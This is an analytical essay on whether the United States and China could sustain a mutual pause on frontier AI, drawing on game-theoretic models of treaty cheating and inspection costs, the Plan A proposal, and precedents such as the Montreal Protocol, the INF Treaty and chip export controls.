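In 1911, Japan joined the United States, Russia and Britain (acting for Canada) in a treaty to save the North Pacific fur seal. Hunters shooting seals at sea were destroying the herds. The four governments banned hunting at sea, and those that owned the breeding islands gave the others a share of the skins. The herds recovered. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, calls the treaty a success. It concludes that a few countries can gain a lot by cooperating, but that a very large group can sustain cooperation only when there is little to gain.

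The economist Scott Barrett (1994) similarly found that when many countries share a resource, treaties that no outside authority can enforce improve little on what would have happened anyway. An agreement to pause frontier AI would mainly need two members, the United States and China, which should make it easier. But a sealing ship had to bring its skins to market, whereas a country could train a stronger model in secret and might gain a lasting lead before anyone found out.

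### What each side gains, and why each would cheat

Gan's model of a leader and a follower also covers an agreement in which both stop developing stronger AI but continue their safety research, so the distance between them stays the same. A 12-month mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, slightly below the 29% the leader could achieve by halting alone. But a mutual pause can last longer without the leader losing its lead. A 24-month pause lowers the risk to 7%, and a 36-month pause lowers it to 2.3%. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79%.

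To work out whether governments would keep such an agreement, Gan gives each a value of 1 for surviving and up to 4 more for controlling the most powerful AI. They split that control equally unless one gets ahead. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. A mutual pause is therefore worth 90% × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each. The other outcomes follow in the same way:

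| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each government is better off by 1.5 if both pause than if both race, 0.9 from lower risk and 0.6 from lower costs. But each could gain another 0.7 by advancing secretly while the other kept its word.

### How much inspection is enough?

Inspection can remove the temptation, because a government that catches its rival in time can resume its own development. The cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Let *w* be the response window, the number of months in which a discovery would still come in time, and let *m* be the average number of discoveries a month that inspectors would make if someone were cheating. The chance of cheating undetected throughout the window is e^(−*mw*), so cheating does not pay as long as

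1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*) ≤ 2.5

This holds if inspectors have at least a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. With a 12-month window, inspectors can meet that standard even if they would need an average of 31 months to find a secret programme. The standard is low, and it deters only governments that weigh the odds as the model assumes. At that threshold, a government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of not being caught in time.

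Inspection also costs money. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. The amount of monitoring therefore has to satisfy two conditions at once:

0.383/*w* ≤ *m* ≤ 1.5/27

The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, and the right side is the most that both countries will pay for. Some value of *m* satisfies both limits only if the response window is at least 6.9 months. Even then, both countries might race, because each will race if it expects the other to.

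### Why the time to respond shrinks

Both countries keep adding compute during the pause. A secret programme that starts in the second year therefore has more chips than one that starts on the first day, and it takes less time to catch up with the paused leader. The visible gap between the countries doesn't change, but the response window gets shorter, so inspectors have to work faster.

| Months since the pause began | Response window, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | What remains of the gain of 1.5 |
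|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

Monitoring uses up the whole gain at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but at least one government would prefer a race to paying for them. The date changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the baseline | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
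|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

At half the cost, the agreement to pause for 36 months lasts until the planned restart is too close for cheating to succeed first. Matching safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both sides, so each will pay more for monitoring and has more to lose by cheating.

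These dates aren't forecasts, because they depend on inputs Gan chose, including the values of survival and control, the three risks, the costs of development and monitoring, and the follower's 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. There is no evidence to guide the values of survival and control. When Gan replaces the three risks with those from the simulated race, the agreement can't hold at first. A race is then so dangerous that a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join in, and the rival knows it. Safety research makes the threat to join the race believable by month 6.1, and cooperation can then hold until month 10.4.

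### What slower growth would change

Since growing compute is what shortens the response window, slower growth in compute should make an agreement last longer. Gan gives a formula for two equal countries, in which a secret programme becomes decisive once it has made 12 months' worth of full-speed progress:

last month = (1/*γ*) × ln[(e^(12*γ*) − 1) / (e^(6.89*γ*) − 1)]

Here *γ* is the monthly growth of research capacity, which is half the growth rate of compute. In the table, only the six-month row is Gan's own result. The other rows are inferences from applying the formula to other growth rates.

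| Compute doubles every | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.8 |
| 6 months | 12.4 |
| 12 months | 21.9 |
| 24 months | 41.0 |

If compute stopped growing, the window would never shrink. The calculation may understate the benefit, since it doesn't account for how slower compute growth would also hold back a programme that began cheating on the first day.

Slow GDP growth would probably help little. Training compute has grown rapidly even while rich economies barely grew. If GDP growth fell from 2% to zero and compute growth also fell by two percentage points, an agreement between equally matched rivals would last about four days longer.

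A steady-state economy could help much more if it capped the electricity that data centres use. At the recent pace of gains in chip efficiency, a fixed cap would let compute double only about every 23 months, which is close to the bottom row of the table. Both countries would need the cap, because limiting compute in one does not slow a secret programme in the other.

Stagnation could also shorten an agreement by making monitoring feel more expensive. If a finance ministry that is cutting hospital budgets counts every dollar spent on inspectors as $1.25, cooperation in Gan's main example lasts until about month 12 instead of month 18.9. But the sums look affordable. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the cost of verification hardware at less than $10 billion, or 0.1 to 1% of what each data centre costs. Letting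 rivals see inside sensitive facilities may be a greater sacrifice than the money, and Gan's game does not include it.

The value governments place on a breakthrough probably matters more. If stagnation raised the value of controlling the strongest AI from 4 to 5 in both countries, the agreement would last until about month 14. If both countries cared less about outgrowing others and the value fell to 3, the agreement would last until about month 30.

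The worrying case is a post-growth country facing an ambitious rival. Suppose control is worth 2 to the post-growth country and 4 to its rival. If the rival cheated, the post-growth country would get 0.4 from joining the race and 0.6 from continuing to wait, so it would wait. No amount of inspection could then deter the rival. A country that has lost interest in winning is less likely to cheat, but it also has more trouble convincing others that it would respond if they cheated.

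### Plan A and its five-year pause

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the most detailed proposal for a mutual pause. Its main scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They let AI advance under a shared ceiling, pause in 2035 at about the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write parts of the plan, explains how it would be enforced. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and move them to data centres that the other side can audit. Alexander thinks new supply would be easy to control because very few companies can design or make advanced chips. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips.

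Five years is much longer than any of the periods in Gan's main example. Because Plan A keeps the two countries level, Gan's formula for equal rivals fits it better. If compute doubled every six months, the response window after five years would be about 16 days, and monitoring would have to cost one-thirteenth as much as in the baseline to keep both governments in the agreement. If compute doubled every two years, the window would be more than five months, and monitoring would have to cost only about a quarter less than in the baseline. This is a rough test, because Gan's model ends at about the level of AI at which Plan A's pause begins.

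Plan A might escape the problem by controlling the chips. In Gan's game, a cheat can secretly use a research programme that grows every month. If every new chip went to an audited site, a cheat would have only the 1.5% of chips it had hidden. Under Gan's assumption that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, 12 months' worth of progress on those chips would take about eight years. The project estimates that a hidden programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects, and members of the team had different intuitions about them.

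A government could also break the agreement openly by seizing the audited data centres on its territory. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that a build-up of compute during a slowdown would make a breakdown more dangerous. If compute doubled every six months for five years, about 1,000 times as much would be available for a sudden race, compared with about six times as much if it doubled every two years. Plan A's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". For example, American chips would be housed in a third country such as Mongolia and would stop working unless China kept sending them coded permission.

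Plan A calls for extremely fast growth. Kokotajlo expects the economy to double every year despite the slowdown, as existing AI takes over more work. This could make restraint more acceptable to a stagnating country, because it would not have to choose between safety and income. But growth that fast would create a new source of rivalry. Alexander points out that if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the American economy would become nine times as large relative to China's in ten years. The plan therefore confines AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties can inspect. Two slow-growing countries would have less to fear from each other. If one grew by 3% a year and the other by 1%, the faster economy would gain only about 22% on the slower in a decade.

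In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a commenter suggested a version that a post-growth government might prefer. It would tightly restrict the supply of compute but let algorithms keep improving, and the commenter thought it could gain 15 to 30 years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would also limit the scale of training, along with dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe applications, so they would give up less than under a general limit on growth.

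### Ozone and missiles

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) later argued that a treaty must do three things together: get countries to join, get them to comply, and require them to change their behavior substantially. Solving one of these problems often makes another worse. For example, after the United States refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, Japan and Canada demanded easier terms before they would join.

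The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, did all three. Members could not trade these chemicals, or products containing them, with countries that stayed outside. The threat was believable because it also helped keep members' industries from moving abroad. Nobody had to carry it out. Poorer countries got more time to comply and, from 1990, money from a fund. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to it by 2007.

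Countries also made only modest sacrifices. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that reasonable substitutes existed and that most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs, which made some willing to act alone. The manufacturers of the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones. Frontier AI has no such substitute, although existing models and specialised systems could provide some of the benefits lost in a pause.

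Politically, American and Soviet arms limits are closer to an AI pause. SALT I, signed in 1972, froze the number of long-range missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, and inspectors visited bases and watched the gates of a missile factory in each country.

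| | Montreal Protocol | INF Treaty | Pause on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What countries give up | Chemicals that have substitutes | One class of missile, while keeping thousands of other nuclear weapons | Stronger general models |
| How others check | Trade and production reports, air samples | Satellites, inspectors at bases and factories | Chip records, audited data centres |
| What a cheat risks | Losing trade | The rival rebuilding its missiles | The rival resuming development |

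Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but can't show whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. An AI pause would therefore need inspections at least as intrusive as those of the INF Treaty. Both sides would also have to give up more, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union depended on medium-range missiles for its survival.

### Did a weak economy bring the Soviet Union to the table?

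By Western estimates, Soviet growth fell from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 2% in the early 1980s, while military spending remained a heavy burden. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that this decline largely explains why Mikhail Gorbachev ended the Cold War rivalry. The political scientist Archie Brown gives more weight to Gorbachev's own ideas and thinks another leader could have chosen differently.

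The timing supports both views. The Soviet economy had been slowing for years when Leonid Brezhnev's government began deploying the SS-20 missiles that the INF Treaty later abolished. Economic strain therefore did not lead to disarmament by itself, but it gave Gorbachev, who already wanted to reduce tensions, a strong domestic reason to do so. The treaty saved little money, but the better relations that followed helped him to announce a cut of 500,000 troops in 1988.

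Other cases are just as mixed. Tight budgets after the First World War were one reason Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, after the Depression had helped strengthen its militarists. In 2023, after a decade in which its economy had grown by only about 1% a year, Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty expired in 2026.

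Economic strain seems to help rivals hold back most when an arms race weighs heavily on their budgets and its benefits are doubtful. Battleships and missiles earned no revenue, but frontier AI does, and it also attracts private investment and offers the hope of growth. A government short of money therefore has less reason to want the AI race to end.

### Could a post-growth club make others join?

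Kallis and colleagues see the Wellbeing Economy Governments partnership as a possible first step towards a post-growth club that penalises outsiders. The partnership's members include Scotland, Wales, Iceland, New Zealand, Finland and Canada. None has a leading frontier developer, and together they produce less than 3% of world output, so losing every customer there would barely reduce an American company's revenue.

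A club that included the whole EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea would produce roughly a quarter of world output. It could refuse to buy models from developers that broke agreed limits, and losing that many customers would hurt any company. *Earth stewardship* describes how such a threat can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem like the stag hunt.

Barrett's work on trade penalties suggests why this would be difficult. More severe penalties are usually less believable, and countries that consider them unfair may retaliate. A ban on the newest models would deprive the club's own hospitals and firms of them, so outsiders might expect the club to back down. A post-growth club that already limited its own data centres would have one advantage, because keeping out models from countries without limits would protect its developers, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban protected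 chemical companies.

The ban would also have to cover members that cheated. Otherwise, a country could join to keep its access to the market and then ignore the rules. A club might influence American companies that need foreign customers, but it would have little effect on a military programme in either country.

### Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals

Some slow-growing countries have more influence as suppliers than as customers. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced kind. Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating these machines need, and about half of all silicon wafers. If both governments restricted these exports, chipmakers everywhere would struggle to expand.

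An embargo would slow the growth of compute, though developers could still train on the chips they already have. In Gan's model, that growth shortens the response window. Between equal rivals, lengthening the doubling time from six months to 12 would make an agreement last about nine and a half months longer. Suppliers could also help inspectors by sharing their records of machines, wafers and chemicals. These would show roughly how many chips each factory could make, so a large secret output would be hard to hide.

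Using this power against the wishes of the United States would be much harder. *Introducing Plan A* describes the countries that make chips as "client states kept on very short leashes". That is too dismissive, since the Dutch and Japanese governments negotiated over export controls for months before restricting more sales to China in 2023. But the result was close to what Washington wanted. ASML makes its light sources in San Diego, and both countries rely on American military protection. They could pressure China with American support, but pressuring the United States would be very risky. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo would bring the countries that hold parts of the chip supply chain into the deal, which suits these governments better than acting alone.

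This kind of leverage also weakens over time. In 2019 Japan tightened its controls on exports of photoresist and two other materials to South Korea during a political dispute. South Korean companies found other suppliers and began making more of these materials at home. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, although it had not yet produced working chips. A long embargo would give China and the United States strong reason to replace Dutch and Japanese suppliers.

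The suppliers would also lose some of their best sources of growth. A club could compensate them, as the Montreal fund compensated poorer countries, but it would have to offer more than they could earn from the AI boom. In 2024 the Dutch government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around Eindhoven, largely to persuade ASML to keep expanding there.
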